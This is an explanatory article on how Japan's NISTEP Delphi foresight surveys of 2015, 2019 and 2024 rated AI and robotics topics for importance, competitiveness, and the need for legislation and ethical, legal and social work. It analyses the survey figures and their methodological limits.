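# How NISTEP's foresight surveys treat the ethical, legal and social conditions for AI

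## The NISTEP surveys and what they ask besides dates

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) is a research institute of Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology. About every five years it surveys thousands of experts about technologies that might arrive over the following thirty years. The survey asks when they expect each technology to arrive, how important it is for Japan, how strong Japan is in it, and what Japan would have to do about skills, money, law and ethics before people there could use it. Every recent round has covered artificial intelligence, robots and automation, so the answers repeatedly record what Japanese researchers think keeps working AI systems from being used in society.

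NISTEP is a small body, with 43 posts and a budget of about 950 million yen for fiscal 2024, according to 岡村 (Okamura, 2024) in *個々人の多様な価値観に基づく「ありたい」未来像の共創*. The survey began in 1971, and NISTEP, founded in 1988, has run it since the fifth round in 1992. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, writes that the survey began when Japan was still catching up with the industrialised nations. Officials saw no strategic vision for science and technology, so they borrowed the method from the United States to build a shared vision that could guide industry, then the main performer of research. Most other countries let such exercises lapse in the 1970s because their forecasts had missed the oil shock. Japan continued because it reasoned that an unpredictable future made it more important to keep the information up to date.

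Since 1996 the Japanese government has also written five-year plans for science and technology, and the surveys now follow the same cycle. The 10th survey (2015) came just before the plan for 2016–2020, the 11th (2019) before the plan for 2021–2025, and the 12th (2024) before the plan for 2026–2030. NISTEP supplies evidence for the plans, but it is hard to establish how much of it the planners use. NISTEP staff presented the 11th survey's results to a committee of the ministry's science council in July 2019, within days of the first release. However, Cuhls reports that an evaluation criticised the programme because policymakers did not know it existed.

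The timing of NISTEP's reports gives some idea of which ones could have influenced the latest plan. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the plan (内閣府, *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画*), an expert panel began work in December 2024 and had a first draft in January 2026. NISTEP's report on the questionnaire came out in May 2025, while the panel was still working (黒木 [Kurogi], 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*). The overall report, which combines the questionnaire with a scan for early signs of change, a study of desirable futures, and scenarios, came out on 6 March 2026, according to the science journalist 小岩井 (Koiwai, 2026), after public comment on the draft had closed.

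### Two rounds of the same questions

The questionnaire follows the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The same experts answer the same questions at least twice, and see the group's first answers before answering again. In the 11th survey, committees with 74 members in all first wrote 702 topics, each a short description of one future technology or social change. Experts answered online between 20 February and 25 March 2019. NISTEP then showed respondents the totals and asked them the same questions again between 16 May and 14 June. Some respondents change their minds when they see the group's answers, and the answers become more similar. In principle the rounds continue until the answers settle, but NISTEP stops after two.

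NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), a set of slides introducing the 12th survey, lists the advantages of the procedure. Respondents answer alone, so rank, authority and the mood of a meeting do not influence them, and they can change their opinions freely. The same slide warns that the method buries minority opinion and may therefore miss breakthroughs. This happened with high-temperature superconductors. A few months before their discovery in 1986, some respondents to the survey then under way wrote that such materials might come early, but the majority disagreed, and the published result omitted the minority's view.

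The superconductor case comes from *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析* (横尾 and 小柴 [Yokoo and Koshiba], 2016), in which two NISTEP researchers checked what the second round of the 10th survey had changed. It had mainly changed the dates. The median year for technological realisation shifted by more than a year on 28% of the 932 topics, and the median year for use in Japanese society on 31%, mostly to a later year. The spread of answers narrowed on 41% of topics for technological realisation and 57% for use in society. Average ratings of importance and of competitiveness held steady on 98% of topics (the researchers ignored shifts smaller than a tenth of the scale). A rating of how far research on the topic must take ethics and public acceptance into account held steady on 93%, and changed mainly where few people had answered.

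The second round changes answers about law, ethics and acceptance very little, so on those questions the survey works much like an ordinary opinion poll of specialists. This also removes a worry about comparing years. NISTEP deliberately based its analysis of the 10th survey on the first round to keep the full range of opinion, whereas the figures for the 11th come from the second, but 横尾 and 小柴 conclude that the two rounds are interchangeable for everything except dates. Their test has limits. Respondents to the 10th survey picked one priority measure from a short list, and the longer list used in 2019 may have given a different result. Also, only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round respondents came back, and they differed from those who left by more than the second round differed from the first, so who answers seems to affect the results more than how often they are asked.

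### Two kinds of realisation

NISTEP asks for two dates because showing that something works and having it in use are separate events. Technological realisation is when, anywhere in the world, a technology reaches its intended performance, for instance when researchers in a laboratory can see how to develop it, or when scientists have explained a principle or phenomenon. Social realisation is when people in Japan can use the result as a product or service or, for some topics, when it has become widespread there.

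A laboratory in California can achieve technological realisation without any rule changing in Japan, but social realisation in Japan depends on the people there who license, insure, buy or object to the technology, so it almost by definition involves law and public attitudes. For topics that involve no device, NISTEP treats the topic as socially realised when an institution is in place, an ethical norm has taken hold, values have formed or society has reached agreement.

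Separate dates for technological and social realisation are a poor fit for topics that are mainly social. One topic in the 11th survey describes a social consensus on how humans and machines (AI and robots) should relate, including new "three laws" for machines and legislation to match. Respondents still had to give a date for its technological realisation. The median was 2035 for both technological and social realisation, as one would expect for something with no laboratory stage.

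### One AI topic through the questionnaire

One example of a survey topic is "dialogue technology that can communicate with people without seeming unnatural", which appears in NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary results for the field of information and communication technology (ICT). In the second round, 242 people answered questions about it.

Respondents to the 10th and 12th surveys first grade their own expertise in the topic. The first question in NISTEP's published list for the 11th is about importance, meaning how much the topic matters to Japan now, given the society the respondent would like to see in thirty years. Respondents choose one of five grades from "very high" to "very low", or "don't know". Coded from +2 to −2, the answers on dialogue technology averaged 0.98, close to "high". The next question uses the same grades for Japan's present international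 competitiveness, and the average was 0.14, barely above the midpoint.

Respondents then give dates for technological and social realisation. They choose among five-year bands, or answer that the technology already exists, that it will never come, or that they don't know. The median dates were 2028 for technological realisation and 2030 for social realisation. For each date, respondents also tick as many policy measures on a list as they think necessary. The lists for the two dates differ in only two places, where business support replaces research support.

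| Policy measure | Needed for technological realisation | Needed for social realisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training and securing people | 71% | 64% |
| More research funding / business subsidies | 68% | 48% |
| Research infrastructure / business environment | 60% | 49% |
| Cooperation within Japan | 30% | 36% |
| International cooperation and standards | 30% | 27% |
| Laws and regulations | 15% | 27% |
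| Ethical, legal and social issues | 21% | 31% |
| Other | 3% | 7% |

People and money rank highest in both lists. Law and ethics are more prominent in the right-hand column than in the left, as they are for all eleven topics in the survey's group on AI and data science, while money and infrastructure are less prominent. One would expect this pattern from the two definitions.

Respondents could tick several boxes, and each tick counts equally regardless of how many they ticked. A figure of 27% for legislation therefore means that about a quarter of respondents thought legislation was necessary. It does not show whether they thought it was urgent or which law they had in mind. In the 12th survey, NISTEP rewrote both lists and allowed at most three choices, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with those of 2019.

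### Where the ELSI option comes from

The second-to-last measure in the table has a history outside Japan. "Ethical, legal and social implications", or ELSI, was a research programme within the US Human Genome Project, which from 1990 spent part of its budget studying how knowledge of the genome might affect privacy, insurance, employment and medicine. The programme's premise was that such questions deserve study alongside the science, before the results are in general use. Many writers, and NISTEP in its questionnaire, use "issues" instead of "implications".

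Hishiyama (2022), in *Expansion of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications in Science and Technology Policy*, traces how ELSI spread in Japanese policy from the life sciences, including genome editing, to AI and information technology and then to economic security. Hishiyama connects ELSI with "comprehensive knowledge", a concept introduced in Japan's plan for 2021–2025, because ELSI research falls largely to the humanities and social sciences. ELSI's biomedical origin is still visible in NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019). Of the eleven topics for which respondents most often chose ELSI as a condition for technological realisation, six are in health and medicine and four are in ICT.

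Taking over the term whole creates an overlap, because the L stands for "legal" and the list also has a separate entry for laws and regulations. An expert worried about who pays when a care robot injures someone could reasonably tick either box, or both.

### Who answers

According to the education and science ministry (文部科学省), NISTEP invited three increasingly broad groups to answer the 11th survey: about 2,000 experts already appointed to its own network, some 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and researchers at large, including about 130,000 users of the national directory researchmap who accept e-mail. The first round drew 6,697 respondents and the second 5,352, a much better response than in the 10th survey. In the ministry's provisional count of the first round, 85% of respondents were men.

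The ICT field, which includes most of the AI topics, had 794 respondents in the second round. Of these, 69% worked at universities and other academic institutions, 22% in companies or other bodies, and 8% at public research institutes. About 85% mainly did research and development, and nearly half were fifty or older. Four years earlier, in the first round of the 10th survey, 52% of the ICT respondents came from academic institutions and 40% from companies and other bodies. Part of any apparent shift in opinion on AI between 2015 and 2019 may therefore come from the change in respondents.

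Nobody answers on all 702 topics, so each topic has far fewer respondents than the survey as a whole. Between 194 and 252 people answered each of the eleven topics on AI and data science, but only 77 answered the one on consensus between humans and machines. The respondents were volunteers, and even in a random sample of 77, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

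"Expert" also has a loose meaning in these surveys. In the 10th survey, about six in ten respondents rated their own expertise in a topic as low, and only one or two in ten rated it as high. In the 12th, people with "low" expertise may answer, and NISTEP defines "low" as having read specialist literature on the topic or heard an expert talk about it.

Eight committees, each with about a dozen members, wrote a total of 836 topics for NISTEP's 12th survey. NISTEP added "AI" to the name of the ICT field and created an eighth field for social problems that cut across disciplines. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and NISTEP planned the second for August and September, open only to people who had answered the first. NISTEP's invitation, *「第12回科学技術予測調査」（文部科学省科学技術・学術政策研究所）専門家アンケートへのご協力をお願いします* (2024), is addressed to people with specialist knowledge of science and technology.

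NISTEP did question ordinary citizens for the 12th survey, but in a separate study of the futures people would like. *第12回科学技術予測調査ビジョニング調査* (岡村 and 山田 [Okamura and Yamada], 2024) describes that study. The Delphi answers come from researchers and others who work close to research. When these respondents name public acceptance or ethics as a condition for some use of AI, they are judging what other people will need or tolerate, and the technology is often one that their own profession builds.

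## How important AI is to Japan and how competitive Japan is in it

In the 11th survey (2019), respondents judged a topic's importance with a desirable future society in mind. They had less guidance on competitiveness, which NISTEP's list of questions defines only as Japan's current international position.

Both scores are averages on a scale from +2 to −2, with "neither" counting as 0. Suppose ten people rate a topic, and three choose "very high", four "high", two "neither" and one "low". The score is (6 + 4 + 0 − 1) / 10 = 0.9. Six answers of "very high", one of "neither" and three of "low" would also give 0.9. The tables for the ICT field give only the average, so readers can't tell from them whether a group mostly agreed or was sharply divided.

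Importance scores are useful mainly for comparing topics with each other, because the committees had already picked topics they expected to matter. All 98 topics in ten of the ICT field's eleven groups scored above zero on importance. Competitiveness scores ranged from −0.64 for a labour market in which over 30% of workers freelance to 0.82 for high-capacity optical communication. On average, respondents did not rate Japan's competitiveness as "high" in any ICT topic.

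### Robots, software and institutions in 2019

The answers on AI and automation in the 11th survey differ a good deal between machines, software and changes to how society is run.

| Kind of topic | Topic | Importance | Competitiveness | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Inspecting buildings and infrastructure | 1.50 | 0.73 | 191 |
| Robots | Helping older people and people with mild disabilities live independently | 1.47 | 0.78 | 175 |
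| AI software | Extracting information from free text and conversation | 1.28 | 0.03 | 252 |
| AI software | Generating natural-seeming text, images and sound | 0.74 | 0.04 | 199 |
| Institutional change | Supporting policymaking with big data and AI | 1.22 | −0.05 | 76 |
| Institutional change | Automation that leaves about 30% of working-age people not working | 0.46 | −0.25 | 104 |

Respondents thought Japan much stronger in robots than in AI software. The nine topics in the group on robotics and connected devices averaged 0.59 on competitiveness, and the eleven on AI and data science averaged 0.07. Even the weakest topic in the robotics group, at 0.44, scored higher than the strongest in the AI group, at 0.21. However, Japan scored 0.63 on a software topic in the group on human–computer interaction, a virtual agent that people cannot easily tell from a real person during a few minutes'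 conversation.

The institutional topics score even lower on competitiveness. All eight topics on policymaking and institutional design fall below zero, as do nine of the ten on business and industry. Most are only slightly below, and fewer people rated them. If answers typically lie about one grade from the average, the margin of error is about 0.2 for a random sample of 76 people and about 0.1 for one of 252. The difference between policymaking support and language processing is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and the robot topics is far too large to be chance.

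The topics ranked in a different order for importance. Language processing and policymaking support scored close to the robots, while generated text, images and sound ranked third from the bottom of the eleven AI and data science topics. Respondents rated them about three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to NISTEP, the ICT topics rated most important tended to be close to practical use or to concern everyday activities. The highest score in the field, 1.57, went to AI, robots and connected devices that would relieve the shortage of farm workers.

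The low importance rating for mass automation is harder to interpret. The question concerned a desirable society, and the topic describes one in which nearly a third of working-age people do not work. Respondents could have marked it "low" because they expected that outcome and disliked it, or because they thought it irrelevant.

NISTEP found no strong correlation between importance and competitiveness across the ICT field. Its scores for the 98 topics in the first ten groups show a moderate correlation (a coefficient of about 0.47). Respondents tended to see Japan as more competitive in the topics they rated more important, but with many exceptions. The robotics group and the group on using digital technology in farming, transport, schools and government both have an average importance of 1.08, but their average competitiveness is 0.59 and −0.11 respectively. Respondents rated Japan fairly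 competitive (0.52) in life-size robots that shop or meet people on their owner's behalf, but gave these robots only modest importance (0.50).

### The 10th survey's verdict on ICT

Four years earlier, in the 10th survey (2015), respondents chose from "very high" (4), "high" (3), "low" (2) and "very low" (1), with no middle option. Importance meant overall scientific and social importance, and competitiveness meant Japan's strength relative to other countries.

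In the overview chapter of its report on that round, NISTEP writes that ICT had many important topics but was less competitive than other fields. The Japanese abstract is less clear, describing the field as important but its competitiveness as "relatively evaluated", and the English version repeats the phrase. Given the overview chapter, the word "low" has probably been left out.

ICT supplied 24 of the 100 topics rated most important among all 932, more than any other field, but only four of the 100 in which Japan was rated most competitive. The highest-ranked of those four came 75th, and three of them concerned high-performance computing. The field covering space, oceans, earth science and basic scientific facilities had 22 topics among the 100 most important and 38 among the 100 most competitive.

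Care for older people was already a priority. A support system that would let older and disabled people live ordinary lives without human carers scored 3.71 out of 4 on importance, putting it among the top 21 topics in the whole survey. According to the abstract, topics related to data science ranked relatively low within their fields on both importance and competitiveness.

These scores cannot be converted into 2019 scores. A respondent who thought Japan's position was about average had to choose between 3 and 2 in the 10th survey, but could answer "neither", worth 0, in the 11th. NISTEP also merged its services field into ICT for the 11th survey, so the field's average covers different things. Both surveys give the same general picture of ICT as an important field in which Japan had few leading positions, but this applies to ICT as a whole, of which AI was only a part.

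### AI topics across the rounds

In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, NISTEP researchers 岸本 and 富澤 (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) tried to follow AI through the whole survey series. They searched a database of about 10,000 past topics for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 122. The 1987 round had 13 and the 1992 round had 14. The number fell to 1 in 2005 and 0 in 2010, then rose to 6 in the 10th survey, 29 in the 11th and 44 in the 12th (2024). Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with the AI booms that began around 1980 and 2010.

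A keyword search finds only topics that contain the keyword, so it misses some topics about AI. Of the eleven topics in the 11th survey's group on AI and data science, only one, on standardising the environment for developing AI software, appears in the resulting list. The topics on language processing, generated text and inspection robots are missing. The steep rise in the count therefore reflects a change in vocabulary as well as in interest.

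岸本 and 富澤 report importance on a scale from 0 to 100 but do not state the formula. Their figures for 2019 fit a conversion from the older scale, (score + 2) ÷ 4 × 100. For example, policymaking support scored 1.22, which converts to 80.5, and they report 81. Under this conversion, one full grade is worth 25 points.

By their figures, AI topics gained importance between 2019 and 2024. In the 12th survey 22 of the 44 scored 80 or more, against 4 of 29 in the 11th. Ten of their short descriptions have one entry from each of the two rounds, and eight of these rose:

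| Topic | 11th survey | 12th survey |
|---|---|---|
| Information systems that eliminate medical errors | 72 | 84 |
| Monitoring for signs of disaster that people would miss | 77 | 84 |
| Social consensus on relations between humans and machines | 74 | 79 |
| Policymaking support | 81 | 85 |
| AI for health using data on food and medicine | 79 | 77 |
| Detecting trouble in the homes of older and disabled people | 85 | 81 |

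The average rise across all ten is about five points, or a fifth of a grade if the formula stayed the same. Part of this modest rise may come from a change in the question's wording. In the 12th survey, NISTEP dropped the reference to a desirable society in thirty years and explained importance through examples: people's happiness and the richness of society, solutions to global problems, and the creation of knowledge. A respondent can connect almost any AI topic to one of these.

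The wording of the topics probably matters too. The 2019 topic in which 30% of working-age people do not work scored 62 on this scale. A 12th-survey topic on using AI to create jobs and halve working hours scored 86, tied for the highest score among that survey's AI topics. Both concern AI taking over a large share of human work, but the newer one describes a result that most people would welcome.

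The ranking within the 12th survey is easier to trust because everyone answered the same question. Respondents scored preventing the spread of disinformation at 85 and the digital reform of public services at 81. General-purpose AI that outperforms specialists scored 79, measures to deal with AI that surpasses humans 78, and AI that can explain its judgements and the grounds for them 76. A personal AI for each individual scored lowest, at 63. As in 2019, uses with an obvious public purpose scored well.

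### One topic with three scores

One topic seems to allow a cleaner comparison because its wording is nearly the same in 2019, in a 2021 follow-up to the 11th survey, and in the 12th survey. It concerns technology that keeps intruders out of personal connected devices and the control systems of critical infrastructure and cars. Its importance score was 1.56 in 2019. 小岩井 (Koiwai, 2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, gives scores of 1.39 for 2021 and 1.85 for the 12th survey, and sees a growing emphasis on resources, disaster prevention and ICT in the 12th survey's top five.

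NISTEP ran the follow-up because the Covid-19 pandemic began after the 2019 survey had finished. As one would expect, the largest change was for an ultralight sensor that quickly detects infection, even in an aircraft cabin, which went from 1.00 to 1.44. The fall of 0.17 for control systems is much smaller and could easily be due to chance, since only 68 people rated that topic in 2019.

The large rise to 1.85 is as likely to come from a change in the index as from a change in opinion. 小岩井 describes the index as running from 0 to 2, whereas the 2019 scale went down to −2. If the 12th survey's index works like the older one, a score of 1.85 means that at least 85% of respondents chose "very high", even if all the others chose "high". The top topic in the 12th survey, on reusing resources in battery manufacturing, scored 1.95, which would require at least 95%. The five leading topics all scored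 1.81 or more, while the highest score in the 2021 follow-up was 1.57.

Scores jumped across the whole top of the table, which suggests that NISTEP calculated them differently or surveyed different respondents. 岸本 and 富澤's figures for the 12th survey add to the doubt, because their highest AI score, 86, would be only 1.44 on the 2019 scale. Control-system security remained a priority, ranking second in the ICT field in 2019 and fourth among all topics in the 12th survey, but the three scores do not establish that it became more important.

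### From competitiveness to international advantage

NISTEP changed its measure of Japan's strength more openly. For the 12th survey, it replaced "international competitiveness" with "international advantage", which it defined for respondents as Japan's lead over other advanced countries in researching and developing a technology or in commercialising it. For some topics, it defined the term as how well developed Japan's institutions and systems are compared with those of the other countries. The five grades stayed the same.

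The new definition suits social topics better. In 2019, respondents had to rate Japan's "competitiveness" in reaching a consensus between humans and machines (they gave it −0.08) and in having 30% of working-age people out of work. Someone who gave Japan a low score on the second topic might have meant that its companies automate slowly, or that its welfare system could not support that many jobless people. With the new wording, respondents can at least judge the institutions directly.

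The competitiveness question also combines Japan's strength in technology and its strength in institutions in one answer. NISTEP did not mark which topics respondents should judge on technology and which on institutions, and many uses of AI involve both. For a care robot, one respondent might rate Japan "high" because of its engineers and another "low" because of its rules on liability, and the average would fall at the midpoint. Japan's score on such a topic could rise or fall between 2019 and 2024 merely because more respondents were thinking about Japan's laws. 岸本 and 富澤 avoid this problem by comparing only importance, so their comparison does not show whether experts think Japan's position in AI has improved.

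## Law and ethics as conditions for AI in the 2015 and 2019 surveys

The 10th (2015) and 11th (2019) surveys both asked experts about ethics, but in different ways, and only the 11th asked separately about law.

In the 10th survey, respondents rated each topic for ethics on the same four-point scale they used for importance. In the 11th, they ticked a box if they thought a topic needed work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). According to 小林 (Kobayashi, 2021), in *ELSIの観点から見た第11回科学技術予測調査結果の特徴*, the questionnaire's examples of such work included drawing up guidelines and building social consensus.

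The same expert can answer these questions differently. For example, an expert might think that software for reading patients' records raises serious ethical questions, but that hospital ethics committees already handle them well. That expert would give a high rating in the 10th survey and leave the ELSI box empty in the 11th. Delivery robots, by contrast, might need a new traffic law but raise few ethical questions.

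The measures listed in the 10th survey were staffing, resources, cooperation, "improving the environment" and "other". An expert who thought a topic mainly needed a new law had to choose one of the last two.

### Ethics ratings in the 10th survey

Ethics had the lowest average of the five properties respondents rated, at 2.4 across all 932 topics. Only 13% of topics reached 3, which NISTEP counts as high. Most of the 108 topics with the highest ethics scores were in three fields, with 35 in services, 31 in health and 27 in ICT. Those 27 made up 24% of the ICT field's topics, about twice the rate across the whole survey. NISTEP concluded that many ICT topics need ethical consideration and counted this among the risks of research in the field.

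Eight of the twenty highest-scoring topics were in ICT, and most of these concerned data about individuals. They included predicting illness from personal health records (3.53), recording people's daily lives (3.46), and analysing social media to predict crimes or purchases (3.40). Only one of the eight was about how people should live with machines. In the services field, a system that works out employees' relationships from records of their behaviour scored 3.66.

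Self-driving cars belonged mainly to the field of social infrastructure, and none of that field's 93 topics was among the 108. The services field had a topic on roads where nobody needs to drive, and 78% of its respondents chose "improving the environment" as the priority for bringing it into use, the highest share for any topic. Experts in 2015 therefore seem to have thought that self-driving depended more on rules and roads than on ethics. NISTEP similarly said of ICT in general that technologies that reach deep into society can be very valuable but tend to clash with existing institutions.

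NISTEP also suggested that ethics affects whether experts expect a technology to come into use, but the evidence is thin. For 66 topics, fewer than half of the respondents expected the technology to be used in Japanese society. Of those topics, 13 (20%) had high ethics scores, compared with 13% of all topics. A gap of that size among 66 topics could easily be due to chance.

### Legislation and ELSI in the 11th survey

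Of the seven fields in the 11th survey, ICT had the greatest need for legislation, and health and ICT had the greatest need for work on ELSI, according to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 S&T Foresight 2019 総合報告書* (2019). ICT ranked high mainly because of topics other than AI. The ICT topics with the highest shares of respondents who thought legislation necessary for social realisation were online voting (90%), the end of cash (81%), everyday payment in blockchain currencies (78%), a secure cashless economy (77%) and automatic drafting of legal texts (77%). Only the last mentions AI. In the group on AI and data science, an average of 23% of respondents thought legislation necessary, and 19% thought work on ELSI necessary. The averages were 58% and 29% in the group on robotics and connected devices, and 61% and 46% in the group on policymaking and institutional design.

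The table gives NISTEP's figures for social realisation. The last column adds up the shares for all the measures except "other", so it shows the average number of these boxes each person ticked.

| Topic | Respondents | Legislation | ELSI | Boxes ticked per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social consensus on relations between humans and machines | 77 | 71% | 69% | 3.6 |
| Robots supporting older people and people with mild disabilities | 175 | 75% | 52% | 4.2 |
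| Unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries | 156 | 74% | 34% | 3.7 |
| Robots inspecting buildings and infrastructure | 191 | 54% | 15% | 3.5 |
| Automation that leaves about 30% of working-age people not working | 104 | 59% | 52% | 3.1 |
| Supporting policymaking with big data and AI | 76 | 58% | 49% | 3.5 |
| Dialogue systems | 242 | 27% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Generated text, images and sound | 199 | 26% | 26% | 2.9 |

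As with dialogue technology, both measures usually mattered more for social than for technological realisation. For support robots, legislation rose from 52% for technological realisation to 75% for social realisation, and ELSI from 36% to 52%. The rise was larger for fully self-driving cars, which need no driver anywhere and which the survey placed under cities and transport. 小林 reports that their ELSI share rose from 37% to 63%, the largest rise among the ten topics with the highest ELSI shares in the whole survey.

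The 63% seems to contradict the 10th survey, which found little connection between self-driving and ethics. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the question also changed. Respondents in 2019 could select ELSI alongside any number of other measures, and the examples given for it, guidelines and consensus-building, cover much of what a respondent in 2015 might have called "improving the environment".

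### Why robots and institutions ranked above software

The 2019 figures support a narrower conclusion than the apparent one, which is that experts worried about robots and social change but not much about AI software.

The robots for which a high share of respondents chose ELSI work among people, either in their homes or in public. The public ones include life-size robots that shop or meet others on their owner's behalf (44%). Only 15% chose ELSI for robots that inspect buildings, and 14% for unstaffed farming with self-driving tractors.

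The share was not always low for software either. For language processing that extracts information from text and conversation, 27% chose legislation and 22% ELSI. For policymaking support, which could well use such software, the shares were 58% and 49%. The difference probably comes from how the committees described the topics. For AI and data science, they mostly named an ability, such as recognising speech or generating images, without saying who would use it or on whom. It is much easier to think of a law needed for a government that bases its policy on AI than of one needed for speech recognition.

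People ticked about four measures for support robots and fewer than three for dialogue systems, so any given measure was more likely to be ticked for the robots. ELSI made up 13% of all ticks for support robots, 11% for dialogue systems, 9% for unstaffed shops and deliveries, and 9% for generated content. Relative to the other measures, then, ELSI mattered about as much for this software as for these robots.

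Legislation, by contrast, accounts for 18% of the ticks for support robots and 20% for unstaffed shops and deliveries, but only 9 or 10% for dialogue systems and generated content. A likely reason is that robots in homes or on pavements come under existing safety, traffic and liability rules that would have to change, whereas few rules restricted programs that write text. The groups also attracted different respondents, and people who build AI software may be less inclined to call for laws on it.

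These answers look odd after the arrival of generative AI. Only a quarter of respondents thought generated text, images and sound needed legislation, and a quarter thought they needed work on ELSI. In *科学技術・イノベーションと社会*, a December 2024 talk to Japanese engineers, 小林傳司 (Tadashi Kobayashi, 2024) listed AI and fakes beside self-driving as recent examples of ELSI in information technology. Respondents expected generated content to be in use in Japan by 2029 and support robots by 2030, yet twice as many chose ELSI for the robots, so the expected timing does not explain the low shares.

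The wording of the question partly explains this result. NISTEP asked what Japan would have to do before a technology could come into use, not what problems might follow. As an answer to that question, 26% holds up fairly well, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and people in Japan could use it without any new Japanese law. But the figure was a poor guide to where ethical problems would appear. A low share for legislation or ELSI means that few respondents saw a barrier to use, and without a barrier, a technology can spread before anyone has dealt with its effects.

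### The agreement between humans and machines

The topic with the highest ELSI share in the ICT field is the social consensus on relations between humans and machines. It is also the hardest to interpret. It covers the consensus itself, new "three laws", legislation, and a stable social and economic system in which machines and people coexist and cooperate. The "three laws" presumably allude to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots must avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority.

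These developments could happen separately. Japan could pass a law on robot liability without any general agreement about machines, and people could accept robots without anyone writing three laws. A respondent who expected the legislation soon but thought the three laws would never be written still had to give one date and one set of measures for all of them.

The topic's goal also overlaps with the measures respondents could select. ELSI work includes building social consensus, so respondents who selected it were partly restating the goal of reaching a consensus. The same applies to legislation, which the topic names as part of the result. The shares of 69% and 71% are therefore weak evidence that experts saw an unusual need for either measure.

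About 24 of the 77 respondents did not tick ELSI, and about 22 did not tick legislation, although the topic includes both. Some may have seen the law as an outcome rather than a measure, and others may have ticked only what seemed most urgent. An empty box therefore does not mean that the respondent thought law or ethics irrelevant, and the same caution applies to the low shares for software.

With only 77 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points even for a random sample, so ELSI's ranking just below legislation could be due to chance. Few of the respondents were specialists. By 小林's figures, 12%, or about nine people, were working on the subject at the time.

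The 10th survey had an earlier version of the topic, which mentioned only robots and added that machines would come to contribute 40% of the economy. Its ethics score of 3.49 was the tenth highest of all 932 topics. Respondents in 2014 expected technological realisation in 2025 and social realisation in 2030, while the 2019 median for both was 2035. Although the wording had changed, experts in both surveys expected social realisation of the agreement in sixteen years.

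### What leads experts to choose ELSI

小林, who teaches research ethics to young researchers at Kyushu University, looked for what the ten topics with the highest ELSI shares had in common, in order to learn what strengthens scientists' sense of ethics. Eight concern medicine or genetics, such as gene therapy using new gene-editing methods (72%) and human organs grown from embryos that combine animal and human cells (69%). The other two are fully self-driving cars and the agreement between humans and machines.

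小林 suggests four reasons why experts may have chosen ELSI:

- Few respondents knew the topic well, and unfamiliarity may have caused concern.
- Most thought the topic important for Japan's future society.
- Most did not rate Japan as competitive in it, so they may have expected to import the technology and worried about that.
- They expected the technology fairly soon, so the work on ELSI had to start early.

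All four reasons are plausible. However, 小林 examined only topics with high ELSI shares, so the analysis cannot show whether topics with low shares have the same features. NISTEP's figures for the 98 topics in the first ten groups of the ICT field allow a rough check of three of the reasons.

Across the 98 ICT topics, importance has practically no correlation with the share of respondents who chose ELSI for social realisation (a coefficient of −0.03), although about two-thirds of the respondents on 小林's ten topics rated their importance "high" or "very high". A supercomputer that does a hundred times more work for the same power scored 1.33 on importance, one of the highest scores in the field, but only 2% of respondents chose ELSI for its technological realisation and 1% for its social realisation.

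Closeness to realisation does not explain a high ELSI share either. Respondents expected technological realisation within ten years for six of 小林's ten topics, but this was normal in the ICT field, where answers peaked between 2026 and 2030 for 84 of 107 topics. The correlation between the expected year and the ELSI share is −0.06. The topic with the highest ELSI share in the field, agreement between humans and machines, is also among those expected to be realised latest.

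Across the 98 topics, ELSI shares tend to be higher where Japan's competitiveness score is lower (a correlation of −0.40), but this comes from the contrast between technical and social topics. Topics on business, policymaking and public services usually have low competitiveness scores and high ELSI shares, perhaps because both answers reflect doubts about Japan's institutions. Among the 53 topics in the five technical groups (AI, computing, robotics, networks and security), the correlation disappears (0.01). Worry about imported technology is unlikely to explain why 52% of respondents chose ELSI for support robots, because Japan's competitiveness score for them was the second highest in the field (0.78).

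NISTEP's ICT tables do not give expertise by topic, so limited expertise is harder to test. On average, 14% of the respondents on 小林's ten topics rated their expertise as high. That is about typical, since only one or two in ten did so in the 10th survey as a whole. Self-driving cars were among the ten topics even though 29% of respondents on that topic rated their expertise as high, the largest share of the ten.

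The topics' subject matter seems a better guide than any of the four reasons. In both surveys, experts connected ethics with technologies that alter people's bodies, collect data about them or act among them, and with changes to how society is run. This is also an inference from percentages. 小林 presents the four reasons as possibilities and says that testing them would require interviewing the experts who answered.

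## Social acceptance as a separate answer in the 2024 survey

The 11th survey (2019) had a single answer for ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI), so a respondent who chose it could have meant privacy, liability, public unease or a missing guideline. NISTEP split this answer for the 12th survey (2024). Experts who thought that something other than engineering or money kept a technology out of use in Japan could now choose among social acceptance, ethics, culture and values, and law.

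The list for social realisation has eight other named options: education, recruiting people, making better use of them, commercialisation, standards, public services, business practice, and cooperation between sectors. NISTEP also changed the question, from which policy measures respondents thought necessary in 2019 to what Japan should deal with first in 2024. It defined "Japan" as the whole of society, including government, universities, industry and citizens, or whichever of these a topic concerned, so an expert who chose social acceptance was not necessarily calling for government action.

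### One care robot, four obstacles

Suppose a company sells a robot that lifts older people out of bed and washes them. The robot works, but several things could still keep it out of Japanese care homes. The right-hand column gives an invented obstacle for each of the four options.

| Option | What it covers | Obstacle for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | Public acceptance and building agreement | The robot is lawful and safe, but residents refuse to let a machine touch them |
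| Ethics | Solving ethical problems and revising ethical norms | The robot films people with dementia who cannot properly consent |
| The way society should be | Rethinking culture, values and lifestyles | Families feel that children ought to look after their parents in person |
| Law and regulation | Repealing, tightening or adding rules quickly and flexibly; special zones and sandboxes | A staffing rule demands as many human carers with the robot as without it |

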